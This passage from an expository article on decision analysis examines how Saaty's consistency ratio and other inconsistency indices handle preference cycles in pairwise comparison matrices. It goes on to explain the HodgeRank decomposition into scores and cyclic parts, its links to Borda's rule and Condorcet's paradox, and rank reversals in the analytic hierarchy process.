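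Any three-option matrix passes Saaty's test if t is at most about 2.76. On his whole-number scale, the mildest cycle of three strict preferences has a 2 in each comparison, which gives a t of 8 and a CR of 0.43, so every such cycle fails the test. A cycle that includes ties can still pass. If a judge is indifferent between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, but finds 3 twice as good as 1, then t is 2. All three indices then have the same values as for the car buyer, whose preferences are transitive.

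Kułakowski (2018), in *Cardinal and Ordinal Inconsistency in the Pairwise Comparisons Matrix*, also found in a simulation that the two kinds of inconsistency do not always grow together. He randomly disturbed matrices at 781 levels of increasing severity, with 100 matrices at each level. The average CI rose almost in a straight line. The average of ζ, in his version that allows ties, fell at first but then levelled off near 0.85, so cycles did not keep increasing as the contradictions in strength grew.

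### Larger matrices that pass with cycles

More options make it easier for a cycle to pass, because CR averages over the whole matrix. Suppose the judge finds option 1 twice as good as 2, 2 twice as good as 3, and 3 twice as good as 1. With only these options, CR is 0.43. Adding a fourth option that the judge considers half as good as each of the others lowers CR to 0.14. Adding a fifth that is half as good as the fourth and a quarter as good as each of the first three lowers it to 0.07. The matrix now passes, although the judge has not changed any answers about the original three options and they still get equal weights. Koczkodaj's index stays at 0.875 throughout, because it depends only on the most inconsistent set of three options.

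Mikhailov and Siraj give a more striking example in *Improving the Ordinal Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*. The judge prefers options 1 and 2 to options 4 and 5, options 4 and 5 to option 3, and option 3 to options 1 and 2. The preferences are fairly weak, with no ratio above 2.5. The matrix has four circular triads out of a possible five, so ζ is only 0.2, yet CR is 0.083. Saaty's weights rank the options 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, which contradicts four of the judge's ten preferences. The ranking 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 would contradict only two.

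Siraj's thesis also estimates how common such matrices are. He first filled matrices at random, using seven scales. On Saaty's 1–9 scale, only 0.26% of matrices with five options passed, and fewer than 1% of those contained a cycle. Cycles were far more common among passing matrices on scales with more steps close to 1. On a scale of the square roots of 1 to 9, 23.4% of the passing matrices were cyclic, and on another that bunches most of its values near 1, 53.3% were. On a scale that stops at 1.5, over 99.9% of random matrices passed. A limit of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable screen for cycles among random judgments on the 1–9 scale, but a poor one when judges use ratios closer to 1.

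Siraj also simulated more realistic judges, who have consistent weights in mind but make errors. He drew a set of weights, built the consistent matrix that follows from them, added a random error to each judgment, and swapped some judgments with their reciprocals to imitate clerical slips. He made 50,000 matrices of each size. The percentages here follow from his counts:

| Options | Matrices with CR of at most 0.1 | Share of these with a cycle | Share of all 50,000 with a cycle |
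|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32,937 | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 26,751 | 7.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 23,535 | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| 6 | 20,351 | 44.9% | 61.1% |
| 7 | 16,817 | 64.4% | 74.0% |
| 8 | 14,794 | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 12,388 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

With three options, passing the test is strong evidence that there is no cycle. This evidence weakens with each added option, and with nine options, a matrix that passes is exactly as likely to contain a cycle as any other. *A heuristic method to rectify intransitive judgments in pairwise comparison matrices* (Siraj, Mikhailov and Keane, 2012) likewise reports that a relatively high percentage of simulated matrices that meet Saaty's criterion are intransitive. The exact percentages depend on the size and frequency of the simulated errors, and deliberately reversing judgments is an effective way to create cycles.

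An index can also lead a judge to revise the wrong comparison. In another of Siraj's examples, the judge prefers option 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each by a factor of two, so t is 8. The judge also rates option 1 nine times better than option 4, but option 3 only twice as good as option 4, despite preferring option 3 to option 1. For options 1, 3 and 4, the larger of t and 1/t is 9, so Koczkodaj's index identifies this set as the most inconsistent. A correction method that Koczkodaj helped to develop then suggests changing the comparison between options 1 and 4. That would reduce the worst contradiction in strength but leave the cycle in place, because option 4 is not part of it.

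Mikhailov and Siraj therefore propose removing cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible, using strength to choose between possible reversals. In their example with five options, two reversals remove all four circular triads and lower CR from 0.083 to 0.055. The judge might not agree to these reversals, however. Brunelli notes that researchers disagree about whether automatic corrections make the results more reliable, but agree that involving the judge is desirable.

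### An experiment with human judges

*Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues, 2010) reports on 454 matrices collected from 227 business and economics students in Budapest. Each student did two tasks with four, six or eight options. They compared the sizes of countries on an imaginary map, which had a correct answer, and compared summer houses by how much they liked them. For each pair, the students first chose the larger country or the better house and then wrote down how many times larger or better it was. Each comparison had its own page, and the students could not turn back.

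| | 4 options | 6 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CR, countries | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Average CR, summer houses | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.126 |
| Matrices with a cycle, both tasks | 1 of 137 | 7 of 157 | 30 of 160 |

Both kinds of inconsistency were more common when there were more options and when the task was a matter of taste. Of the 38 matrices with a cycle, 34 concerned the summer houses. The order of the questions had no clear effect on either kind.

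Only five of the 454 matrices were consistent. Another 38 contained a cycle, and the rest, about 90%, were transitive but had inconsistent strengths of preference, like the car buyer's. When students compared four summer houses, the average matrix came close to Saaty's limit, yet at most one of the 69 students gave cyclic answers.

Saaty's test did better here than in Siraj's simulation. It rejected 28 of the 38 cyclic matrices and accepted ten. There were 82 country matrices with eight options, and because their average CR was only 0.014, at least 71 must have been below 0.1 and passed. Even if all ten accepted cyclic matrices had eight options, they would make up at most one in seven of the matrices of that size that passed, compared with 79% in the simulation. This suggests that the simulated judges reversed their preferences far more often than real ones do, and that cycles in accepted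 matrices are a real but much smaller problem than the simulation implies. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because judging areas on a map is easy.

### Averaging the judgments of a group

Siraj and colleagues also report that when a group merges its members' matrices, inconsistency in strength decreases, but inconsistency in order may not.

The usual way to merge matrices is to take the geometric mean of the members' ratios for each pair. According to Brunelli, one researcher claimed in 2000 to have proved that the group's CI can never exceed that of its most inconsistent member. Others found a gap in the proof, and sound proofs followed in 2012. One is in *Acceptable consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in analytic hierarchy process* (Grošelj and Zadnik Stirn, 2012), which shows that if every member's matrix passes Saaty's test, so does the group's. With three options,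 this holds because the logarithm of the group's t is the average of the logarithms of the members' t values, so it cannot lie further from 0 than the most extreme of them.

No such guarantee holds for cycles. Suppose that three judges hold Condorcet's three rankings and that each gives a ratio of 2 for every preference:

| | a12 | a23 | a31 | Order | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.046 |
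| Judge 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.046 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.046 |
| Geometric mean | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | cycle | 0.046 |

Every judge is transitive and passes the test. The group matrix passes with the same CR, but it is a cycle.

A group matrix can also be perfectly consistent when the individual judges are not. If one judge's cycle runs from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and another's runs in reverse with the same strengths, the two cancel out. Brunelli therefore warns against treating a group's low CI as proof that its judgments are reliable, since its members may be very inconsistent.

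### What the size of an index means

Brunelli and Corrente (2025), in *Do Inconsistency Indices Measure Inconsistency of Preferences?*, argue that nothing in the theory justifies reading a CR of 0.1 as 10% of the inconsistency of a random matrix. Researchers have tested indices against lists of reasonable properties, but those properties concern only which of two matrices is more inconsistent. If three matrices score 1, 2 and 6, the third is the most inconsistent, but the increase in inconsistency from the second to the third is not necessarily larger than the increase from the first to the second.

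All the indices of strength put the three matrices with three options in the same order, because each index rises with t. But the judge who answered 9, 9 and 2 is about 32 times as inconsistent as the car buyer according to CR, 29 times according to the geometric index, and only twice according to Koczkodaj's. The midpoint between a consistent matrix and one with a t of 4 is a t of about 2.7 for both CR and the geometric index, but 1.6 for Koczkodaj's.

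Brunelli and Corrente propose to settle such questions by asking the person who uses the index. They borrow the idea of a measurable value function from decision theory, in which equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in felt value. An inconsistency index would be measurable if equal increases in the index matched equal increases in the inconsistency the user perceives.

To find such an index, the analyst can show the user a judgment that fits the weights perfectly and another that is off by a factor of 4, then ask what size of error lies halfway between them. The analyst then looks for a formula that matches the answer in a family of indices with an adjustable parameter. One member of the family exactly matches an answer of 49/16, or about 3.1, but none matches 9/4. In the second case, Brunelli and Corrente conclude only that the family is too narrow, not that the user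 is wrong.

This makes the index depend partly on the user's attitude, so it is not fully objective. But the underlying criticism is sound. A ratio between two index values has no clear meaning unless something fixes the units, and dividing by the average for random matrices does not fix them. The 0.1 limit therefore doesn't show that a matrix is one-tenth as inconsistent as a random one, though it can still serve as a convention for when to ask a judge to reconsider.

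### Why Arrow's theorem does not apply to one judge

One judge who compares options on one criterion provides at most one ranking, so there are no multiple rankings to combine, and Arrow's theorem does not apply. A rule that copied this ranking would meet all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, which serves no purpose with a single voter because there is nobody else to overrule.

Saaty's test does not ensure that each judge in a group has the transitive ranking that Arrow's framework requires. The judge with the mild cycle passes the test, with a CR of 0.029, but has no such ranking. The judge who answered 9, 9 and 2 has a clear ranking that the framework could use, despite a CR of 1.49. This weakens Peniwati's claim that the AHP escapes the theorem when judgments are consistent enough, because judges who pass the test may have no rankings to combine.

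## Splitting comparisons into scores and a cyclic remainder

A judge with a mild cycle can pass Saaty's test because the test measures only the size of the contradictions. Whether contradictions produce a cycle also depends on how far apart the options are. In 2008, Jiang and colleagues proposed a method, later named HodgeRank, that separates these two quantities by splitting any set of pairwise strengths into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that they cannot.

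### The case of three options

Let y_ij be the natural logarithm of a_ij, so that y12 is positive when the judge prefers option 1 to option 2. Any three judgments then have the form

y12 = s1 − s2 + c
y23 = s2 − s3 + c
y31 = s3 − s1 + c.

Here s1, s2 and s3 are scores, and c is an equal amount that circulates from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Adding the three lines cancels the scores and leaves 3c = y12 + y23 + y31. The right-hand side is the logarithm of the triad ratio, so c = (ln t)/3. Since y13 = −y31, subtracting the third line from the first gives y12 + y13 = 2 × s1 − s2 − s3. Only differences between scores matter, so we can choose scores that add up to 0. The right-hand side is then 3 × s1, so s1 = (y12 + y13)/3. The other two scores follow in the same way.

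These scores minimize the total squared error in fitting the judgments. Each judgment is off by c, for a total of 3c². Changing the scores would change the three errors by amounts that add up to 0, so the total would rise by the sum of the squares of those changes.

Suppose now that s1 ≥ s2 ≥ s3. A strict cycle can run in either direction:

- **1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1.** All three logarithms must be positive. For y31, this requires c > s1 − s3. The other two are then positive as well.
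- **2 over 1, 3 over 2, 1 over 3.** All three logarithms must be negative. For y12 and y23, this requires c to be negative and larger in size than both s1 − s2 and s2 − s3. Then y31 is negative as well.

Any nonzero c makes the judgments cardinally inconsistent, but they form a cycle only if c outweighs the differences in score. The table applies this condition to four judges. The cyclic share, which Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio, is 3c² divided by the sum of the three squared logarithms.

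| Judgments | c | s1 − s3 | Cyclic share | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a12 = 2, a23 = 3, a13 = 3 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 6% | 1 over 2 over 3 |
| a12 = 9, a23 = 9, a13 = 2 | 1.23 | 1.93 | 45% | 1 over 2 over 3 |
| a12 = 4, a23 = 4, a31 = 2 | 1.16 | 0.46 | 93% | cycle |
| a12 = 1.2, a23 = 1.2, a31 = 1.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 100% | cycle |

The car buyer in the first row has scores of 0.60, 0.14 and −0.73, and c is much too small to overturn the gap of 1.33 between the first and last. With the same scores, t would have to rise from 2 to more than 54 to produce a cycle in this direction. In the third row, the scores are 0.23, 0 and −0.23. Alone, they would make y31 equal to −0.46, but c adds 1.16, so the judge prefers option 3 to option 1 by a factor of two. The judge in the second row has a larger c but no cycle, because the scores are further apart.

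The cyclic share is a better guide to cycles than t. With three options, a share below one third rules out a cycle, a share above two thirds guarantees one, and either outcome is possible in between. The share equals (y12 + y23 + y31)² divided by three times the sum of the squares. If all three numbers have the same sign, there is a cycle, and the numerator is at least the sum of the squares, so the share is at least one third. If one has the opposite sign to the other two, there is no cycle, and the share is less than two thirds.

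The same method works for differences, such as winning margins in sport. The American Mathematical Society (2012) gives an example from American college football in 2010, in which three teams each beat one of the others. Oklahoma's margin over Texas Tech was 39 points, Texas Tech's over Missouri was 7, and Missouri's over Oklahoma was 9, so c is 18.3. The scores are 10 for Oklahoma, 0.7 for Missouri and −10.7 for Texas Tech. The cycle runs against the order of the scores, and c exceeds both gaps between adjacent teams, 9.3 and 11.3. The cyclic share is 61%.

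These scores rank Oklahoma first, Missouri second and Texas Tech third, which contradicts two of the three results. Ranking Missouri above Oklahoma would contradict only Texas Tech's seven-point win. Least squares puts Oklahoma first because it gives great weight to Oklahoma's 39-point win. Its advantage is that finding the scores only requires solving a set of linear equations, while finding the ranking that contradicts the comparisons least is very hard when there are many options.

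### Triangles and longer loops

With more options, Jiang and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each option and a line for each pair that somebody has compared. The strength y_ij is a flow along the line between i and j. If several people compared a pair, y_ij is their average and w_ij is their number. HodgeRank chooses the scores that minimise

the sum of w_ij × (y_ij − s_i + s_j)² over all compared pairs.

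When the scores fit best, the weighted errors at each option add up to 0, since otherwise a small change in that option's score would improve the fit. As much of the remainder therefore flows into each option as flows out of it. A flow that never starts or ends must run in loops, so the remainder is cyclic. The part the scores reproduce is called the gradient part, by analogy with water flowing downhill.

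The remainder has two parts. The curl part consists of flows around triangles, meaning sets of three options that have all been compared with one another. The curl of a triangle is y12 + y23 + y31, which equals ln t. The harmonic part adds up to 0 around every triangle but not around some longer loop.

A square is the smallest graph on which a flow can have a harmonic part. Suppose a judge compares option 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1, preferring the first of each pair by a strength of 1. The scores are all equal and there are no triangles, so the whole flow is harmonic. If the judge also compares options 1 and 3, preferring 1 by a strength of y13, the new edge divides the square into two triangles with curls of 2 − y13 and 2 + y13. The curls add up to 4, so at least one triangle is inconsistent whatever the value of y13. The flow no longer has a harmonic part, because flows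 around the two triangles now account for the loop.

If every pair has been compared, triangles fill every loop, so the harmonic part is always 0. For example, if every pair of currencies trades directly, traders who cannot profit from any circuit of three currencies cannot profit from a longer one either.

Jiang and colleagues show that consistency on every triangle also guarantees overall consistency on incomplete graphs whose loops can all be filled with triangles, but they note that no such result holds for transitivity. For example, suppose a judge prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1, and prefers a fifth option to all of them, but never compares 1 with 3 or 2 with 4. Each of the four triangles contains option 5 and is transitive, even though the other four options form a cycle. The preference strengths, however, must be inconsistent on at least one triangle, because adding up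 the four triangles' curls cancels every comparison with option 5 and leaves y12 + y23 + y34 + y41, which is positive.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the curl part is large and the harmonic part is small, a ranking is unreliable for options ranked close together but reliable for those ranked far apart. For example, food lovers might disagree about how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to order caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This is plausible for the food example, but a small harmonic part is weak evidence for it, because the harmonic part is always 0 on complete data, however unreliable the ranking is. Comparing each curl with the gaps in score is more informative.

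### Film ratings and exchange rates

Jiang and colleagues made this comparison using Netflix film ratings. The full dataset covers about 17,000 films and 480,000 customers over 74 months, and about 99% of the possible ratings are missing. They selected six films whose average ratings had drifted up or down over the years. To reduce the effect of this drift, they compared two films using only ratings from customers who had rated both in the same month.

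They measured the strength of preference in three ways:

| Measure | Cyclic share | Top three films, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in stars | 0.77% | *Shakespeare in Love*, *Witness*, *October Sky* |
| Average logarithm of the ratio of stars | 1.15% | *Witness*, *Shakespeare in Love*, *October Sky* |
| Share of customers preferring one film minus share preferring the other | 0.30% | *Shakespeare in Love*, *October Sky*, *Witness* |

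All three measures rank *Interview with the Vampire* fourth, *Dune* fifth and *The Waterboy* last. Their rankings differ only for films with similar scores. On the third measure, for example, *October Sky* scores 0.111 and *Witness* 0.107.

To find the doubtful pairs, Jiang and colleagues divided each triangle's curl by three times the score gap between two of its films. This is the same ratio of c to the gap as in the condition for three options, except that the scores come from all six films. Its absolute value exceeded 1 in only two cases (3.6 and 4.1), both involving *Witness* and *October Sky*. The data therefore do not determine which of these two films should rank higher, even though the overall cyclic share is tiny.

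A low cyclic share also does not show that a ranking is correct. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with scores from a website that collects film reviews. The third measure has the lowest cyclic share, but its ranking differs from the reviewers' order on three of the 15 pairs of films, while the ranking from the average difference in stars differs on two. Ranking the films by average rating gives an order that differs on four.

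Their second dataset, the exchange rates between seven currencies on 6 November 2007, has no cyclic component apart from rounding. Changing a dollar into euros, then pounds, then back into dollars returns one dollar, and the same holds for all 35 sets of three currencies. HodgeRank recovers a single price list, with the pound at 3.57 and the dollar at 1.71, which reproduces the quoted rate of 2.09 dollars to the pound. The rates came from an online converter that may have calculated them from such a list, so this is more a check on the method than a finding about markets.

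### The row geometric mean and Borda's rule

On complete data with equal weights, HodgeRank gives the same scores as the row geometric mean. The errors for option i add up to 0, so the sum of s_i − s_j over all options j equals the sum of y_ij. Since the scores add up to 0, the first sum is n × s_i. This gives

s_i = (y_i1 + … + y_in) / n,

which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of row i.

*HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank* (Tran, 2012) connects these scores with Saaty's eigenvector method. Tran raises every ratio in the matrix to a power k, computes the eigenvector weights and takes their kth root. As k approaches 0, the result approaches the row geometric mean.

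Adding a pure cycle leaves the row geometric means unchanged but can change the eigenvector weights. Csató gives an example with four options in which option 1 is eight times better than option 4 and all other pairs are equal. Options 2 and 3 tie under both methods. Doubling the ratios of 1 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 1 adds a pure cycle. The row geometric means stay the same because, in each row on the cycle, one entry doubles and another halves. But the eigenvector weights of options 2 and 3 become 0.226 and 0.239, so option 3 moves ahead of option 2 even though option 3 is not in the cycle.

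Csató proves that the row geometric mean is the only method that both recovers the right weights from every consistent matrix and ignores cycles added to any three options. Adding such cycles can turn any complete matrix into a consistent one with the same row geometric means, so a method with both properties must give the same weights as the row geometric mean. The proof doesn't establish whether a method should ignore cycles. Doing so spreads an error evenly over three judgments, which is reasonable without further information, but two of them may be accurate and the third entirely wrong.

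HodgeRank gives Borda's ranking when y_ij is a majority margin, the number of voters who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. A voter who ranks option i in place r prefers it to n − r options and prefers r − 1 options to it, so the voter adds n + 1 − 2r to the sum of row i. Borda's rule gives the option n + 1 − r points, so the voter's contribution is n + 1 less than twice those points. This difference of n + 1 is the same for every option, so the row sums and the Borda totals produce the same ranking.

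Zwicker (1991) had already split majority margins into a Borda part and a cyclic part in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, and used the split to explain Condorcet's paradox. A voter who ranks A, B, C contributes a margin of 1 to A over B, B over C, and A over C. The scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, and c is 1/3, so even a single transitive ranking has a cyclic part. This part favors C over A by 1/3, but A's score exceeds C's by 4/3, so A still beats C. Condorcet's other two voters, who rank B, C, A and C, A, B, have the same cyclic part. Adding the three votes cancels the scores and leaves a cyclic part of 1, so the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

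The inconsistency in each voter's comparisons comes from counting every preference as 1, not from confusion on the voter's part. A ranking doesn't record how strong each preference is. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, consistency would require A to beat C by 2, but that preference is also counted as 1.

A cyclic part can also change a majority's order without producing a cycle. Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, gives an example with 33 voters:

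| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A1, A2, A3 |
| 9 | A1, A3, A2 |
| 1 | A3, A1, A2 |
| 5 | A3, A2, A1 |
| 2 | A2, A3, A1 |
| 10 | A2, A1, A3 |

The majority prefers A2 to A1 by one vote, A2 to A3 by three, and A1 to A3 by 17, so its ranking is A2, A1, A3. But the scores are 5.3 for A1, 1.3 for A2 and −6.7 for A3, so Borda's rule puts A1 first, although 17 of the 33 voters prefer A2 to A1. The rankings differ because the cyclic remainder c is −5, which is large enough to reverse the gap of 4 between A1 and A2 but not the gap of 8 between A2 and A3.

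Saari treats the cyclic part as an error to remove, which favours Borda's ranking. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* disputes Saari's case against majority rule. The split shows mathematically that A1 wins because of the comparisons with A3, but it does not settle whether those comparisons should override the majority's direct preference for A2.

### What the impossibility theorems establish

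Jiang and colleagues write that the impossibility theorems show that inconsistency, "or, rather, intransitivity", is inevitable in any sufficiently sophisticated method of combining preferences. The correction matters because Arrow's theorem concerns only intransitivity, and rules such as Borda's avoid even intransitivity.

Cardinal inconsistency is not inevitable either. If every customer had rated all six films, the average difference in stars between two films would equal the difference between their average ratings, leaving no cyclic remainder. The 0.77% remainder in the Netflix data arises because different customers rated different pairs of films.

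Later in the preprint, Jiang and colleagues say that the impossibility results "do not apply" to HodgeRank. They argue that their data are cardinal and incomplete, and that the theorems concern intransitivity while their method deals with inconsistency in strength. Their main reason is that HodgeRank reports the cycles that obstruct a ranking as well as looking for one. The section on social choice in the 2011 journal version omits this passage.

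Arrow's framework does not cover incomplete or cardinal data, but HodgeRank also accepts complete rankings, coded as majority margins, and Arrow's theorem applies to those. In that case, HodgeRank produces a transitive ranking because it violates IIA, as Borda's rule does. Reporting the cyclic component is useful, but the ranking still violates IIA.

Saari's example can illustrate the violation if the nine voters who rank A1, A3, A2 move A3 to last place. No voter changes their mind about A1 and A2, but the majority for A2 over A3 grows from 3 votes to 21. The scores become 5.3 for A1 and 7.3 for A2, so A2 overtakes A1.

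On complete data, the formula for the scores shows how a third option can have this effect:

s_i − s_j = y_ij − (1/n) × the sum of (y_ij + y_jk + y_ki) over all other options k.

The score gap is the direct comparison minus a correction for the curl of every triangle that contains both options. If all the curls are 0, the correction is 0 and no third option can affect the gap. But votes coded as margins have nonzero curl. When one of the nine voters moves A3 from second place to last, the curl of that voter's ranking rises from −1 to 1, and the voter's contribution to the gap between A1 and A2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3. Nine such changes turn A1's lead of 4 into a deficit of 2.

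## Rank reversals in methods that use ratios

A third option can also affect how two others rank when a single judge gives ratios instead of votes. Decision analysts call it a rank reversal when two options swap places even though the judge still prefers the same one.

### Changing one judgment

With three options, the row geometric mean gives option 1 a weight of (a12 × a13)^(1/3) and option 2 a weight of (a23 / a12)^(1/3), before scaling. Dividing one by the other gives

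w1/w2 = (a12² × a13 / a23)^(1/3).

Only a12 compares options 1 and 2 directly. Suppose a judge finds option 1 twice as good as option 2, and option 2 six times as good as option 3. The consistent value of a13 is then 12, and the formula gives w1/w2 = 2. If the judge lowers only a13, to 1.2, w1/w2 falls to the cube root of 0.8, about 0.93. Option 2 now ranks above option 1, although the judge still finds option 1 twice as good. The judge's preferences contain no cycle, since their order is 1, 2, 3 in both cases.

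In terms of the triad ratio t, this is the previous section's formula for score gaps without the logarithms:

w1/w2 = a12 / t^(1/3).

Option 2 overtakes option 1 once t exceeds a12³, which is 8 here. Lowering a13 to 1.2 raises t to 10, which is enough to reverse their order, but Saaty's test would reject this matrix because its CR is 0.53. A weaker preference is easier to overturn. If a12 is 1.2, a23 is 2 and a13 is 1.2, then t is only 2 and the matrix passes with a CR of 0.046. But w1/w2 is 0.95, so option 2 ranks above option 1 even though a12 favors option 1.

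Deleting an option can have the same effect. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give a matrix with five options and a CR of 0.07. The judge rates b twice as good as a, but the eigenvector weights are 0.34 for a and 0.31 for b. The main reason is option e, because the judge rates a four times as good as e but rates b only equal to e. Without e, the weights are 0.34 for a and 0.42 for b. These judgments contain a cycle, since b beats a, a beats e, and e ties with b. However, the reversal does not require the cycle. If the judge rated b 1.1 times as good as e, the preferences would be transitive, and the row geometric mean would still rank a first with e included and b first without it.

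Analysts can sometimes avoid such contradictions between weights and judgments. Weights are efficient if no other weights fit one judgment better without fitting another worse. In *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, Furtado and Johnson (2026) show that if a matrix has no ties and no cycles, some efficient weights agree with every preference. In the example with a13 = 1.2, the weights 12, 6 and 1 do so, matching the first two judgments exactly and missing the third by a factor of 10. By Furtado and Johnson's formulas, w1/w2 can take any value from 0.2 to 2 among efficient weights for this matrix, so efficiency alone does not determine which option should come first.

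However, if a method always produces scores and recovers the right weights from consistent judgments, third options must sometimes affect how it ranks a pair. Suppose its ranking of two options depended only on the judge's ratio for that pair. Every ratio above 1 occurs in some consistent matrix, where the method ranks the preferred option higher, so it would have to rank the preferred option higher in every other matrix too. But if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can do this for all three pairs. This resembles Arrow's conflict between independence and transitivity, but it relies on cycles in one judge's answers, which Arrow's framework excludes.

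### Adding a copy of an option

Consistent judgments prevent these reversals within a single matrix. The AHP, however, combines several matrices, one for each criterion. In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that this step can reverse a ranking even when every judgment is consistent. Ishizaka and Siraj set out an example of this type with three equally important criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Final score | Final score after adding D |
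|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D, a copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

The AHP scales the weights under each criterion so that they add up to 1. With only A, B and C, it divides the scores under the three criteria by 11, 11 and 18, and B comes first. Adding D raises these totals to 20, 12 and 27, and A comes first, although nobody has changed a judgment about A, B or C.

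B's lead over A on each criterion shows what has happened:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 8/11 | −8/11 | 1/18 | 0.06 |
| With D | 8/20 | −8/12 | 1/27 | −0.23 |

At first, B's advantage on criterion 1 exactly offsets A's advantage on criterion 2, so criterion 3 determines the ranking. D scores well on criterion 1 and badly on criterion 2, so adding it almost halves B's advantage on criterion 1 but hardly reduces A's on criterion 2. With a single criterion, the division would shrink all scores by the same factor, so it could not change their order.

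Removing copies before the analysis does not solve the problem. An option that scores 8, 1 and 1 is worse than B on two criteria and no better on the other, but adding it instead of D also puts A first. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) reports that even removing a criterion that does not distinguish between the options can reverse a ranking.

### Dyer's criticism and Saaty's defence

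Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that the method's rankings are arbitrary if the judge sets the weights of the criteria independently of the options. "Criterion 1 matters as much as criterion 2" has no definite meaning until someone says how much of each is being compared. One point on criterion 1 adds as much to a final score as one point on criterion 2 without D, but only 60% as much with D, even though the judge never said that criterion 1 had become less valuable.

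Saaty replied in the same issue of *Management Science* with *An Exposition of the AHP* (1990). He denied that the method was "arbitrary simply because it does not adhere to the axioms" of utility theory, as quoted by Kang and Stam in *PAHAP*. He expanded on this the following year in a conference paper, *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. He argued that people with enough experience can rate each option against a fixed standard, so adding an option does not change the others' ranks, and that people without such standards can only compare the options with one another, so a new option may rightly change the order.

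In one of his examples, a woman is choosing between two hats. She finds hat A three times as good as hat B in style, which has a weight of 0.4, and equally good in rareness, which has a weight of 0.6. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. The shop then brings out a second copy of A. She now finds B six times as good as A in rareness, and B scores about twice as high as A. Her change of mind is reasonable, but it does not justify the reversal in Belton and Gear's example. She has changed a judgment about A and B, so even a method that ranks them using only judgments about those two could reflect the change.

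Another of Saaty's examples does keep the judgments about the pair fixed. Product A is five times as good as B in quality but only a third as good on price, and the two criteria matter equally. A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.46. Adding product C, which matches A in quality but is half as good as A on price, changes the scores to 0.34 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.28 for C. Saaty explains that C makes A look overpriced. But earlier in the paper he describes a well-known marketing effect with the opposite result, in which shoppers who prefer a $150 product to a $300 one may switch to the $300 one once a similar product appears at $1,000. In his calculation, adding the expensive product moves the one it resembles from first place to second. A's price score hardly changes, but its share of the weight for quality falls from 0.83 to 0.45 because C takes an equal share.

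Dividing a criterion's weight in this way makes sense when a quality loses value as it becomes more common. Saaty borrows the case of a company that prefers Jack to Susan only because it needs his computer skills. Once it has hired John, who also has those skills, it no longer needs Jack's and prefers Susan. Kang and Stam describe a superficially similar case in which two applicants for one job have equal computer skills. The AHP divides the weight for this criterion between them, even though neither is less useful because the other applied.

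Saaty is therefore right that new options can change a sensible person's preferences, but his method makes the adjustment automatically, whether or not anything has become scarcer. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversals do not invalidate the method but do require identifying the situations that suit it. Dyer's point is harder to answer, because even someone who wants scarcity to count has no reason to expect dividing by the total to give it the right weight.

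### Proposed repairs

Belton and Gear suggested dividing the scores under each criterion by the best score instead of the total. In their example, the best score is 9 on every criterion with or without D, so B stays ahead. Saaty and Vargas answered in 1984 with a case in which a new option becomes the best on one criterion and reverses the ranking. In Belton and Gear's example, a new option that scores 18, 1 and 1 halves the other options' rescaled scores on criterion 1 and puts A ahead of B, although the new option finishes behind both.

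Software for the AHP now offers both procedures. The "distributive mode" divides by the total, and the "ideal mode" divides by the best score. Users are usually advised to choose the distributive mode if other options should affect the result, as when scarcity matters, and the ideal mode if they should not. But the ideal mode prevents rank reversals only while the best score on each criterion stays the same.

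Another repair changes the weights of the criteria whenever the options change. To keep each point worth as much as it was before D was added, the three weights would have to change from one third each to 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, and B would then stay ahead of A. This repair follows Dyer's diagnosis most closely. Its drawback, as Kang and Stam note, is that the judge must reassess the criteria every time someone adds or removes an option.

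Another method multiplies scores across criteria instead of adding them. B beats A under this rule because the product of its three ratios to A, 9 × 1/9 × 9/8, is greater than 1. The comparison doesn't use any other option's scores, and dividing a criterion's scores by any total leaves the ratios unchanged. Ishizaka and Siraj object that multiplication favours compromises. Someone who likes apples and pears equally should prefer 15 apples and one pear to five apples and four pears, but the products are 15 and 20. This is a good objection when the criteria can be added in a common unit, as pieces of fruit can, but many criteria have no common unit.

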